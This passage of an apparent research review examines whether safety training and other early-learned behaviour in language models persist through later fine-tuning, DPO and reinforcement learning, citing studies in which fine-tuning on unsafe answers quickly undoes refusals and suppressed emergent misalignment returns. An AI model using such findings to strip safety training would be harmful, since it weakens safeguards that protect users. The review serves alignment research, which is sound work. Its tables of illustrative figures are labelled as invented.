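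These models had also seen more music in total. To remove that advantage, Feng and colleagues gave every model one pass through the music and varied how they split it between pretraining and the second stage. With 300 million tokens and an even split, a model would see 150 million in each stage. Moving music into pretraining made the immediate loss worse, since less remained for the stage devoted to it, but improved the retained loss.

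Their account of this result is not entirely consistent. They say retention improves steadily as more music moves into pretraining, which would make it best to move all of it, but they also conclude that the best split puts some music in each stage. Either way, the music did not last best when all of it was saved for the second stage, immediately before the chemistry, so a rule that the most recent material always lasts best can't explain the result.

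The researchers also varied the learning rate and other settings across four combinations of datasets. At 135 million parameters, early exposure improved the tradeoff between keeping the old material and learning the new in all four. At 1 billion parameters, it helped with music but did not noticeably improve the tradeoff for FLAN, a set of instructions and answers. It did help with Tulu 3, a more modern instruction dataset that includes some safety examples. The evidence is therefore weaker for assistant behavior than for subject knowledge.

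At a larger scale, Feng and colleagues could only look for a correlation. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on chemistry after its SFT, then measured how much worse it became on 50,000 of its SFT examples. It forgot less on familiar examples, meaning those the base model already predicted well. Among examples that the model predicted equally well after SFT, it forgot about a quarter as much on the familiar ones as on the unfamiliar ones. Familiarity may have protected these examples, but they may also be more like ordinary text, and chemistry training might do less damage to the model's performance on such text.

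### Why early exposure could help

Feng and colleagues explain their results with a two-layer linear network, similar to the one Anguita and colleagues analyzed. The strength of each feature is again the product of two weights, and gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other. If both are zero, neither can change, however useful the feature would be. If both are 0.1, the feature's strength is only 0.01, but training can make it grow.

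Some features in this model matter in all three stages and have the same ideal strength in each, so learning them causes no conflict. Others are active in all three stages, but their ideal strength is higher on the target data than in the other stages. A third group is active only on the target data.

Without early exposure, pretraining never develops the features in that final group, and they remain at zero in the second stage. The network can fit the target data only by strengthening features that the other stages also use. Fine-tuning weakens those features again, and the network forgets the target data. With early exposure, the features specific to the target data grow during pretraining, and the second stage can build on them. The fine-tuning data doesn't activate them, so their gradient is zero and they stay unchanged, like the unused third weight in the earlier linear example.

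Suppose a feature has ideal strength β and the target data make up a fraction α of pretraining. The network learns the feature once its effective strength, αβ, passes a threshold, so a strong feature can be learned from a small amount of target data.

The theory explains the forgetting better than it explains why the models performed similarly before fine-tuning. In the linear network, a feature stuck at zero leaves an error on the target data that second-stage training cannot remove, so the two kinds of model should differ immediately, but in the experiments they were almost equal. Real networks start from random weights and probably can develop new features in the second stage, though perhaps more slowly than they can adapt existing ones. The predicted persistence also depends on fine-tuning never activating the special features. That is plausible when a model learns music and is then trained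 on chemistry, but less so when it learns to refuse requests and is then rewarded for answering.

### Evidence from other kinds of data

Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with music in larger runs, reported in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on up to 200 billion tokens, with small amounts of music, chemistry or mathematical proofs mixed in throughout, and then fine-tuned each model on the same specialist data. For music, mixing in the specialist data during pretraining matched the best result of ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning, with 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens. The models also forgot less of their general knowledge. Mixing general text into fine-tuning instead did not close the gap.

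Baek and colleagues recommend introducing specialist data as early as possible, but with only 30 million tokens of music, they found that adding it in the last tenth of pretraining worked better than including it throughout. They attribute this to overfitting from too many repetitions. But the late run (1% music over 20 billion tokens) and a run with music throughout (0.1% over 200 billion) both used 200 million music tokens, or nearly seven passes through the dataset, so the number of repetitions alone can't explain why the late run did better.

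A dedicated early phase can also work where mixing does not. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on sequences of instructions that add an item to a stack or remove the most recently added one. Each sequence ended with the stack's contents, so the models had to keep track of them. This phase used about 1% as many tokens as the language training that followed.

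Models trained on stack sequences before language training predicted ordinary text about as well as models without that phase, or slightly worse. But after fine-tuning on questions that require several linked facts, they scored up to 3.9 points higher on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answers. Mixing the stack sequences into language training helped far less, and putting them after language training eliminated the benefit.

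Here the imprint affected what the models could learn rather than what they kept, so it is closer to plasticity than to persistence. The stack task may build general mechanisms for tracking information that language training then uses, and these would be most useful if they came first. Safety text may instead shape a specific response that later web text can overwrite.

### How the two findings fit together

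The experiments with safety text and music differ in more than timing:

| | Lu and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier placement | One block, followed by 500 million tokens of web text | Spread throughout pretraining |
| Same data again before the final stage? | No, though SFT taught refusals | Yes, in the main experiments |
| Training that caused the loss | DPO or reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on another subject |
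| Measure | Percentage of harmful requests refused | Loss on held-out text |

When data is spread through pretraining, some of it comes late. Feng and colleagues' mixed models trained on music until pretraining ended, and then trained on it again. In Lu and colleagues' safety-first branch, the web text could overwrite the branch's earlier learning before SFT built on it.

In both Harwani and Zheng's Exposure Therapy and the music experiments, the early samples appear again later in training, so neither shows that a model would retain what it learned from samples it saw only early on.

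Early exposure still helped when the amount of music was held fixed, but the early music was also mixed with web text. The benefit could come from the mixing, whenever in training it happens, because a model trained on both together needs weights that suit both. One result supports this: adding 1% general text to the second stage also helped the smaller models retain what they had learned about music, though it had little effect at 1 billion parameters.

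The final stages differ too, since rewarding helpful answers can directly counteract a habit of refusing. Feng and colleagues did not test preference optimization or reinforcement learning, and Lu and colleagues did not test text spread throughout pretraining, so on the current evidence both findings can be true.

### Curvature as a rival explanation

A latent imprint may also have little to do with features for music or refusal. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, trace forgetting to how sharply the loss rises when the weights move. Near a minimum, the increase in the old loss is approximately

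½ × (distance moved)² × curvature,

where the curvature is measured along the direction of the new training. If two models have the same loss and move the same distance, but one has twice the curvature, it forgets twice as much.

Watts and colleagues pretrained models with an optimizer that favors weights for which nearby weights also have a low loss. When they fine-tuned one of these models, with 60 million parameters, on code, its loss on general text rose by about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a normally trained model that had learned the code equally well. The advantage remained when they compared models with the same loss before fine-tuning. Using this optimizer only for the 50-billion-token midtraining of OLMo 2 1B reduced forgetting by 31% after training on mathematics.

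The learning rate can have a similar effect. Watts and colleagues found that models forgot less when the final learning rate decay was shorter. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that one model's forgetting rose suddenly at the point in pretraining where the learning rate began to fall and the curvature grew. The learning rate can therefore confound a test of timing by changing the curvature as well as the size of the updates.

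Lu and colleagues found that DPO moved the web and safety branches about equally far, so distance, the first part of the formula, doesn't explain the difference between them, but curvature still could. The formula assumes that the model starts near a minimum, where the slope is close to zero. A model may not be near a minimum for refusals after SFT, so it also matters how much DPO's direction points toward refusing less.

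Curvature and special features may describe the same thing. If music relies on features that chemistry doesn't use, the loss on music will be flat in the directions that chemistry training moves the weights. The two explanations differ when the loss is flatter in general, because that should help the model keep many skills, whereas special features should protect only the skills that use them.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

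A direct test would fix the amount of safety text and vary when it appears and how concentrated it is. Researchers could pretrain 1-billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens, including 500 million tokens of safety text, on four schedules: a block near the start, a block at the end, an even mix throughout, and an even mix through the first 90% with none after that. A constant learning rate would keep the size of updates the same at every position. Several pretraining seeds per schedule would show how much results vary by chance.

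The researchers would then use SFT to teach every model to refuse. One version would reuse scenarios from the safety text, as the music experiments reused their data, and another would use unrelated scenarios. Next, the researchers would check that the models assign similar probabilities to refusals, as well as refusing equally often. They could then put copies of each model through DPO, reinforcement learning and benign fine-tuning, and measure both refusal rates and losses.

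The schedule that stops at 90% is the most informative. Five billion tokens of ordinary text would follow its last safety document, ten times the amount that removed the protection in Lu and colleagues' swap. If protection depends on recency, this schedule should give little and the final block should give the most. If early exposure builds lasting features, this schedule should do nearly as well as mixing throughout, especially when SFT covers the same scenarios again. Comparing it with the block near the start would then help separate the benefit of early exposure from that of mixing.

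A test that needs much less compute could use the branches that Lu and colleagues already have. Researchers could take the exact weight changes that DPO made to the web branch and add them to the safety branch as it stood after SFT. If the safety branch still kept more of its refusals than the web branch did, it must be less sensitive to the same change. If it lost as many, its protection must come from DPO having moved it in a different direction.

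## The order of post-training stages

Developers usually run SFT first, then preference optimization, then reinforcement learning. A later stage can undo part of what an earlier one taught. In Lu and colleagues' models, for example, DPO weakened the refusal behavior that SFT had taught. An earlier stage can also change what a model learns from a later one.

### Why the stages do not commute

Two operations commute if they give the same result in either order, as adding 3 and adding 5 do. Post-training stages generally don't, which Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, write as

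U_B(U_A(π)) ≠ U_A(U_B(π)).

Here π is the model, which gives a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. U_A is the whole of stage A, treated as an operation that takes one model and returns another, and U_B is the equivalent for stage B. The inner operation happens first, so the left side means A then B. Strictly, π has to include the network's weights as well as these probabilities, since two models with the same probabilities can respond differently to further training.

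To illustrate the inequality, suppose an untrained model has two possible answers, one short and one detailed, and gives each half the time. The SFT examples are 90% short and 10% detailed. Reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a detailed answer and 0 for a short one, with a penalty for drifting from the model that entered the stage. *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* (Niu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard solution to this kind of problem, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

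With β = 0.5, the multiplier for the detailed answer is about 7.4. If SFT comes first, it lowers the detailed answer to 10%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 45%. If reinforcement learning comes first, it raises the detailed answer from 50% to 88%, and SFT then lowers it to 10%. If SFT had reduced the detailed answer's probability to zero, reinforcement learning could not have raised it again, because the formula multiplies the existing probability.

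Niu and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning after SFT cannot lower the SFT loss and generally raises it. In the example, it rises from 0.33 to 0.62. The loss cannot fall because they assume that the model already matches its SFT examples exactly, which gives it the lowest possible loss. The theorem doesn't imply that the increase is large. They also argue that SFT after reinforcement learning lowers the reward. They found both effects in a 600-million-parameter model they trained to judge whether sentences were grammatical.

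Another reason real reinforcement learning depends on the earlier stage is that the model generates its own training data, whereas an SFT dataset stays the same whichever model trains on it. GRPO compares a model's answers to the same prompt, so if they all get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that eight attempts will all fail. If SFT first raises its success rate to 20%, that chance falls to 17%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives this as the reason for running SFT first.

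DPO uses a fixed set of answer pairs, but its loss also depends on a frozen copy of the model, usually from the previous stage. Changing the earlier stages can therefore change both the loss and the starting weights. *Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) describes how alternating between SFT and DPO can make a model move back and forth between the best weights for each, without settling at a good compromise.

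### Swapping two stages

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, ran SFT and reinforcement learning in both orders on a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. They measured average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | Accuracy, percent |
|---|---|
| Neither | 34.0 |
| SFT only | 47.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 49.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 52.5 |
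| Reinforcement learning, then SFT | 37.4 |

Recency alone does not explain the 15-point gap between the two orders. If SFT had overwritten the earlier stage, the model trained with reinforcement learning first should have scored about as well as the one trained with SFT only, but it scored 10 points lower. Fu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had reduced the model's plasticity. Their evidence is the model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy was very low after reinforcement learning, rose sharply when SFT began, then fell slowly and leveled off after about 90 steps. Adding a penalty for drifting during SFT raised the final accuracy only to 38.3%.

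Another possibility is that the SFT settings didn't suit a model in that state, although Fu and colleagues report tuning the settings for every method. Their method, which applies SFT and reinforcement learning together, reached 59.1%. That fits the two-weight model, where mixing the tasks led to a solution that neither order reached, but the method also changes how much each kind of training counts.

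Even two stages that use the same algorithm can fail to commute. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on one objective and then another, and repeated this in the opposite order. They scored each model by the share of answer pairs on which it favored the better answer more strongly than the original model had, so 50% means no overall change. These are the final scores:

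| Objective | Score if trained first | Score if trained last |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 61.4 | 59.7 |
| Helpfulness | 55.4 | 57.8 |
| Verbosity | 80.1 | 83.9 |
| Coherence | 57.0 | 59.8 |

The top two rows come from one pair of objectives and the bottom two from another. Verbosity and coherence, which form one pair, both show a recency effect. In the other pair, training on harmlessness first gave better results on both objectives. But the differences are only about two points, and another random seed might change them.

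Harmlessness lasted much better with a different dataset that taught it more strongly. The model scored 95.6% after harmlessness training and 95.9% after further training on helpfulness. How well harmlessness lasts therefore depends on the data as well as the order of training.

Bhandari and colleagues found that the second objective's gradients were nearly at right angles to the first's. They had expected that forgetting might occur because the two objectives pushed the weights in opposite directions. A small enough step at a right angle should leave the first objective almost unchanged, so the forgetting probably came from effects that build up over many steps. They measured only the small set of extra weights they trained, and they scored fixed answers, not new ones written by the models, so a change in these scores may not produce an equal change in what a model writes.

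### How one stage prepares a model for the next

Acikgoz and colleagues studied SFT, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, a small student model writes an answer and a larger teacher model assigns a probability to each token in it. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one. As in reinforcement learning, the student's earlier training affects which answers it writes and therefore what it trains on.

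Their main experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student and a 14-billion-parameter teacher, and they averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark. They describe three cases in which the result of one stage depended on earlier training.

In the first case, they prepared the student in different ways before distillation. The teacher scored 42.1%.

| Preparation | Before distillation, percent | After distillation, percent |
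|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 29.2 |
| 150 steps of SFT on the teacher's correct answers | 33.4 | 35.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 38.5 | 28.4 |

The student prepared with reinforcement learning had the highest accuracy before distillation but finished last. Distillation made it steadily more similar to the teacher, as intended, but its accuracy fell. It finished close to the student that had no preparation, which suggests that distillation removed most of what reinforcement learning had added. The student prepared with SFT kept its accuracy, but it had gained most of it before distillation.

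The second case concerns how the teacher was trained before distillation. Reinforcement learning raised the teacher's accuracy from 42.1% to about 57%, and the best accuracy its students reached during distillation rose from 33.6% to as much as 43.7%. When Acikgoz and colleagues instead trained the teacher on its own correct solutions, neither the teacher nor the student improved much. A better teacher can therefore help, but the students' gain isn't an order effect, because the improved teacher had received extra training.

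The third case compares SFT and distillation as preparation for reinforcement learning. The two groups of student models started reinforcement learning with similar accuracy, with the SFT group slightly ahead on average. After 260 steps, the distillation group scored 38.5% to 43.1%, and the SFT group scored 33.4% to 36.8%. The distillation group's advantage is a latent imprint in a skill, because it appeared only during later training. Differences in entropy didn't explain it. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that distillation helped because it had already trained the students on their own answers, as reinforcement learning does.

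The ranges cover students taken from different points in the first stage, not repeated runs with different seeds. In two smaller models, the students prepared with distillation also finished ahead, but they had started ahead too, so those results are weaker evidence of a hidden difference.

None of the three cases tests both orders of the same two stages, but the first and third together come close. With the same student and teacher, reinforcement learning followed by distillation ended at 28.4%, while the reverse order ended at 38.5% or higher. The two cases also differed in the amount of training and in which mathematics problems each method used, because the first stage always used one set of problems and the second stage another.

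A smaller experiment in the paper reordered the same teachers. A 1.7-billion-parameter student went through four rounds of SFT and distillation, with teachers that had received different amounts of reinforcement learning. Going from the least trained teacher to the most trained worked better than the reverse. This is weak evidence, because each order was run only once and many of the student's answers hit the length limit.

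The advantage of starting with SFT can also fade. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with and without prior SFT, and reports that SFT helped most early in training and less later. This is compatible with the third case, where the students prepared with SFT stopped improving by about step 100 while the others kept improving.

According to *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), when a model loses some of its ability to handle unfamiliar problems during SFT, reinforcement learning can restore part of that ability, but not if SFT has gone on too long. Developers therefore can't simply choose the model with the best score after SFT. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) also warns that higher scores after SFT may not lead to better performance after reinforcement learning.

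### Hysteresis in DPO

A system shows hysteresis if its state depends on its past settings as well as its current one. For example, a steel needle can stay magnetized after someone removes the magnet. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) looked for a similar effect in DPO by changing β, the constant that multiplies the preference gap in the loss.

Pollanen trained Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, along two paths. The short path used β = 0.01 for 200 steps. The long path used β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then β = 0.01 for another 200. Both ended at the same setting, and Pollanen ran each with five seeds. The scores below measure how much more probability the model gave to correct answers than to incorrect ones, so higher is better:

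| Test | Short path | Long path | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims (sycophancy) | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

The long path gave worse average scores on all three tests. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the path had no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. The p-value for sycophancy, the only one of the three that concerns a disposition, was not below 0.05.

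This is weak evidence that the path mattered. The long path had twice as many training steps, and the experiment had no comparison run of 400 steps at β = 0.01. Longer training alone could have caused the decline. The tests were also tiny, with three questions on logic, four on format and two on sycophancy. The two significant results would not remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. A second significance test, based on ranks, gave p = 0.0625 for logic, although that is the lowest value it can give with five pairs of runs.

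The scores also varied widely between runs. In a separate run with the same settings as the short path, the sycophancy score was +1.25, compared with an average of −0.75 in the hysteresis experiment. This difference is about twice the one between the two paths.

Pollanen interprets the result as lasting damage from too much pressure to satisfy preferences, and treats a larger β as more pressure. But in the theory behind DPO, a larger β keeps the model closer to its frozen copy. In a short training run, a larger β makes the early gradients stronger but makes them fade sooner as the preference gap grows. Even if the training path did matter, it would be unclear whether excessive pressure was the reason.

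### Documents that change what later examples teach

Model spec midtraining, which Li and colleagues proposed in May 2026, uses an earlier training stage to change the effect of a later one. The model first trains on documents explaining its model spec, which sets out how the developer wants it to behave, and is then fine-tuned on examples. The important comparison keeps the fine-tuning examples the same and changes the documents.

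Suppose the examples show an assistant asking permission before it deletes files. They fit both a rule of asking before every action and a rule of asking only before actions that can't be undone. A model already trained on documents explaining the second rule might ask before sending an email but not before sorting a list. A model already trained on documents about the first rule would ask in both cases, even though both models learned from the same examples.

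In Baines and colleagues' experiment with trading crews, the documents largely determined which motive a model followed after fine-tuning on assignments that fit either. There are two ways to explain such a result. The documents may have taught a disposition that simply persisted through fine-tuning, or they may have changed how the model generalized from the examples. To tell these apart, researchers need to test the models both before and after fine-tuning. The invented figures below show how often a model asks permission in new situations:

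| | Without documents, percent | With documents, percent | Effect of documents, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence: before fine-tuning | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| Persistence: after fine-tuning | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Changed generalization: before fine-tuning | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| Changed generalization: after fine-tuning | 40 | 75 | 35 |

With persistence, the documents affect the model before fine-tuning, and some of that effect survives it. With changed generalization, a kind of latent imprint, the documents have almost no effect until the model is fine-tuned on the examples. Real results may combine the two, and testing only after fine-tuning can't separate them. OpenAI's researchers suspected something like changed generalization in their midtraining study.

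This distinction affects what a developer should expect from further training. A disposition that merely persists from earlier training is likely to weaken as training against it continues. If the documents changed how the model interpreted its fine-tuning examples, fine-tuning also reinforces the resulting behavior, but only while the examples allow more than one interpretation.

Probability theory roughly explains why. If the documents make one rule nine times as plausible to a learner as another, any number of examples that fit both rules equally well will leave the odds at 9 to 1. But two examples that are each ten times as likely under the second rule change the odds to 9 to 100. Gradient descent doesn't follow this calculation exactly, but in Baines and colleagues' experiment, a few examples that favored profit largely overrode the charter.

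The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes preference optimization after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as reshaping behavior that the model can already produce. SFT makes certain behaviors available, and preference optimization then changes how likely the model is to produce each one.

Changing the content of the documents doesn't show that they have to come first. To test that, researchers could train one model on the documents before the examples and another on the same documents afterward. If the documents guide how the model interprets the examples, they should have more effect when they come first. If they work just as well afterward, the model probably learns the rule from the documents directly.

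## Whether later training erases earlier behavior or covers it

Two hypotheses could explain why DPO made Lu and colleagues' models refuse less often. Under the erasure hypothesis, later training destroys whatever in the weights produced the old behavior. Under the suppression hypothesis, the network keeps it but learns something that overrides it, so the old behavior can come back.

An invented example shows why erasure and suppression are hard to tell apart. Suppose the strength of a behavior is a + b, where a comes from early training and b from later training. Early training sets a to 5. Erasure returns a to 0, while suppression leaves a at 5 and sets b to −5. Either way, the behavior has strength 0. If training on unrelated material then halves b, the suppressed behavior returns at strength 2.5 and the erased one stays at 0. If the unrelated training changes neither number, both stay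 at 0, so a behavior that fails to return may still be in the weights.

Losing the newer behavior doesn't prove that later training only suppressed the earlier one, since a model that forgets its safety training might act in some third way. The evidence for suppression is stronger if the model moves back toward its own earlier behavior. Researchers also test how quickly a model relearns the old behavior, whether a small change to the weights restores it, and whether the activations still carry the information behind it.

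### The compression argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that fine-tuning pulls a model away from what it learned in pretraining and further fine-tuning lets it spring back.

They treat a language model as a program for compressing text. A standard coding method stores a token that the model gave probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes 3. Predicting text better is therefore the same as compressing it into fewer bits. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most bits overall by compressing its largest dataset well.

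The theorem concerns a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset, and an even smaller dataset for later fine-tuning. As the smallest dataset grows, compression of the other two worsens at rates roughly inversely proportional to their sizes. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, compression of the alignment data worsens about 1,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining and alignment datasets to two springs joined end to end. The larger dataset corresponds to the stiffer spring, which stretches less under the same pull.

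But the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, so taken literally, it predicts that the amount of data matters but the order doesn't. In practice, fine-tuning also doesn't usually return to the pretraining text, so gradient descent doesn't directly train the model to keep compressing that text well. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that their assumption about how probability is distributed within each dataset is a weakness.

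### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues looked for two signs of elasticity. The first was resistance, meaning that a model moves back toward its pretrained state more easily than further away from it. They fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets, saving three checkpoints each time. They then trained earlier checkpoints to imitate the answers of later ones (forward) and later checkpoints to imitate the answers of earlier ones (backward). Training loss was lower going backward in all 27 comparisons. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the loss was 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward, though in another comparison the two were almost identical, at 0.1719 and 0.1721.

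This is weak evidence of a pull toward pretraining. The later checkpoints had more practice at writing answers, which could lower their loss on any answers, and the earlier checkpoints' answers may have been easier to predict.

The other sign was rebound, in which a more thoroughly aligned model reverts faster. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models that had seen more of the positive or safe examples scored better at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The fall then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models nearing their pretrained state.

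Rebound also seemed to increase with model size and the amount of pretraining data. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly afterward. Ji and colleagues saw the same pattern with more pretraining when they compared TinyLlama, a small model, after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. If this holds generally, alignment will get more fragile as developers train larger models on more text. But the amount of pretraining data varied by a factor of only 1.5, and larger models may just learn faster from any examples, including bad ones.

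The rebound experiments also trained the models directly toward the opposite behavior, so the scores would probably have fallen with or without elasticity. A better test would use fine-tuning that doesn't push the models toward either behavior.

### Rebound without a pull toward pretraining

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation. They define a model's alignment score, S, as the probability that its answer counts as aligned, and split the change in S during SFT into two parts. The driving force depends on the training examples, and the rebound force depends on the answers the model currently gives. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force on a single token is proportional to

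−S × Σ(p⁺)² + (1 − S) × Σ(p⁻)².

Here p⁺ is the probability of each possible token when the answer turns out aligned, and p⁻ is the corresponding probability when it turns out misaligned. Each sum is 1 if the model always uses the same token, and smaller if it spreads its probability over many tokens.

Suppose a model gives aligned answers 90% of the time, and its misaligned answers have four equally likely opening words. If its aligned answers always open with "Sorry", the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25, or −0.875. If they also have four equally likely openings, the force is only −0.2. The theory therefore predicts that refusals learned from varied examples will last longer. Unlike the spring in Ji and colleagues' account, this force doesn't depend on the pretraining distribution. When the two sums are equal, it is zero at S = 0.5, wherever the model started.

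Huang and colleagues tested the theory on base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using three seeds. After safety training, fine-tuning on unsafe answers quickly returned the models to their original safety rate, however long the safety training had lasted. Rebound also occurred in the other direction, as a few steps of training on benign answers removed most of the emergent misalignment they had induced. Both results also fit elasticity, because in each case the model moved back toward its original behavior.

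To test whether safety declines even when training doesn't directly target it, Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned the safe models on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The models became less safe, and among models at the same level of safety, those that had learned from more uniform refusals declined faster. This supports their prediction about variety. It is less clear evidence about the effect of unrelated material, because every model had already trained on Alpaca before its safety training, so the second round may have partly restored that earlier state.

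Their strongest evidence against full erasure comes from a three-stage experiment in which they taught a model a behavior, reversed it, and then taught it again. They started the last stage from checkpoints whose scores were as close as possible to the original model's, so that all the models began at about the same level. Models that had spent longer in the first stage relearned the behavior faster in the third, much as animals often reacquire an extinguished response quickly. This held for safety, emergent misalignment, and positive or negative film reviews.

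The difference in relearning is a latent imprint. A pull toward pretraining doesn't explain it, because that pull should be about equally strong for models at the same distance from their pretrained behavior. The difference also means that a few steps of harmful training could bring back emergent misalignment that benign fine-tuning had apparently removed. However, models with equal scores may give different probabilities to particular answers. Huang and colleagues couldn't measure the two forces directly in models this large, and they describe their results as consistent with the theory, which covers only SFT on limited data.

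*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea of elasticity to individual fine-tuning examples and reports that some cause much more reversion than others. A model could therefore revert after fine-tuning on one harmless dataset but not after fine-tuning on another.

### Harmless training that changed little

Tice and colleagues' models allow a sharper test of elasticity because post-training moved them in opposite directions. With no system prompt, it roughly halved the rate of misaligned choices in the model trained on misaligned examples but slightly raised it in the model trained on aligned ones. If later harmless training lets a model return toward its base state, the first rate should rise and the second should fall.

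Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, using nearly the same settings as in SFT. The rates stayed close to their post-training levels, and the researchers conclude that this setup gives no evidence of elasticity.

They first reported the opposite in an early draft. After about 120 million tokens of similar material, the baseline and the model trained on misaligned examples appeared to return to their base rates, while the model trained on aligned examples stayed well behaved. The pattern disappeared when they used about six times as much data and a slightly different mixture, and they no longer trust the original result. The models also changed between the two versions, so the second experiment wasn't an exact replication, but the early result shouldn't count as evidence that models revert.

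The null result shows that the models' answers were stable, but not how the network stores them. The multiple-choice questions had already appeared in both midtraining and SFT, so they were less likely to change the models than new material would have been. And as in the example with a and b, a suppressed behavior can stay suppressed if the new training doesn't affect whatever suppresses it.

Sam and colleagues' models, by contrast, became much less safe after one pass through school mathematics. Part of the difference may come from what the researchers measured. Every mathematics example shows the model answering a request, which works slightly against a habit of refusing but has less effect on whether the model picks the honest option from two described actions. Training material with harmless content may still affect the disposition being tested.

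### What happens inside the network

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an invented language with a fully known grammar, so that they could separate what a model does from what it still represents. The grammar replaces one symbol with a pair, then replaces each symbol in that pair with another pair, and so on for four levels, which gives strings of 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol could be replaced by any of six interchangeable pairs, which acted like synonyms. After pretraining, Luo and colleagues removed half of these synonyms from the grammar and continued training only on strings built from the rest.

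The researchers measured how often the models still wrote the deleted synonyms. They also swapped a deleted synonym into the earlier part of a string and compared the model's activations before and after the swap. A similarity near 1 between the two sets of activations means the model still treats the synonyms as equivalent.

The deleted synonyms soon fell from about half of the models' choices to nearly zero. The similarity stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training. During that time, the models could still use deleted synonyms in their input to predict the next token, although they hardly ever produced them. Luo and colleagues found a similar delay in a model they pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

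The two kinds of forgetting also responded differently to the learning rate. Halving it doubled the time suppression took but quadrupled the time before the representations changed. Random drift would produce the quadrupling. If each step moves the weights a distance η in a random direction, n steps move them about η√n, so the number of steps needed to cover a given distance is proportional to 1/η².

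In the linear example, a weight that later tasks never used stayed at 5 forever. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that in a real network, noise in the updates can slowly erode such weights. Weight decay sped this up, and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented it.

Choices higher in the grammar took longer to suppress. According to the formula that fits Luo and colleagues' results, the highest-level rules lasted about five times as long as the lowest-level ones when three of the six synonyms remained. They explain that a high-level choice is only weakly correlated with any single token, so it produces a weaker training signal. A disposition such as honesty is also only loosely tied to particular words, so it might be slow to suppress too, but they didn't test dispositions.

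Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, show that whether later training erases a behavior or covers it depends on which weights can change. They used a tiny network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them, so the features must share space. They then trained it to stop reconstructing one feature, B, while still reconstructing the others.

When they froze the part of the network that does the compressing, B's signal remained but no longer reached the threshold for producing an output. Resetting one number, the bias on B's output, raised detection of B from 0.505 to 0.815, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network also stopped producing B's output when the compressing part could learn at the same rate as the rest, but in that case the same reset left detection at 0.501. A linear probe of the four numbers reached only 0.511.

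Training that doesn't target an old feature can weaken it as well as uncover it. When Samanta and colleagues trained only the other 15 outputs, B's contribution still shrank because its signal interfered with theirs in the shared space. More flexible probes still found traces of B, so a linear probe's failure to detect a feature doesn't prove that training erased it.

Their control experiments also show that a stronger output doesn't necessarily mean the network has recovered the earlier behavior. A different change to the network made B's output much larger, but mostly on inputs where B was absent. Similarly, a language model that starts refusing every request hasn't recovered a tendency to refuse harmful ones.

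This toy network differs from a language model in many ways, and its features were unusually crowded. These differences may explain why B's signal faded within 5,000 steps, while the signal in Luo and colleagues' models lasted long after the behavior disappeared. Samanta and colleagues also penalized B directly, whereas Luo and colleagues only left the deleted synonyms out of the data.

### Behavior that researchers implanted

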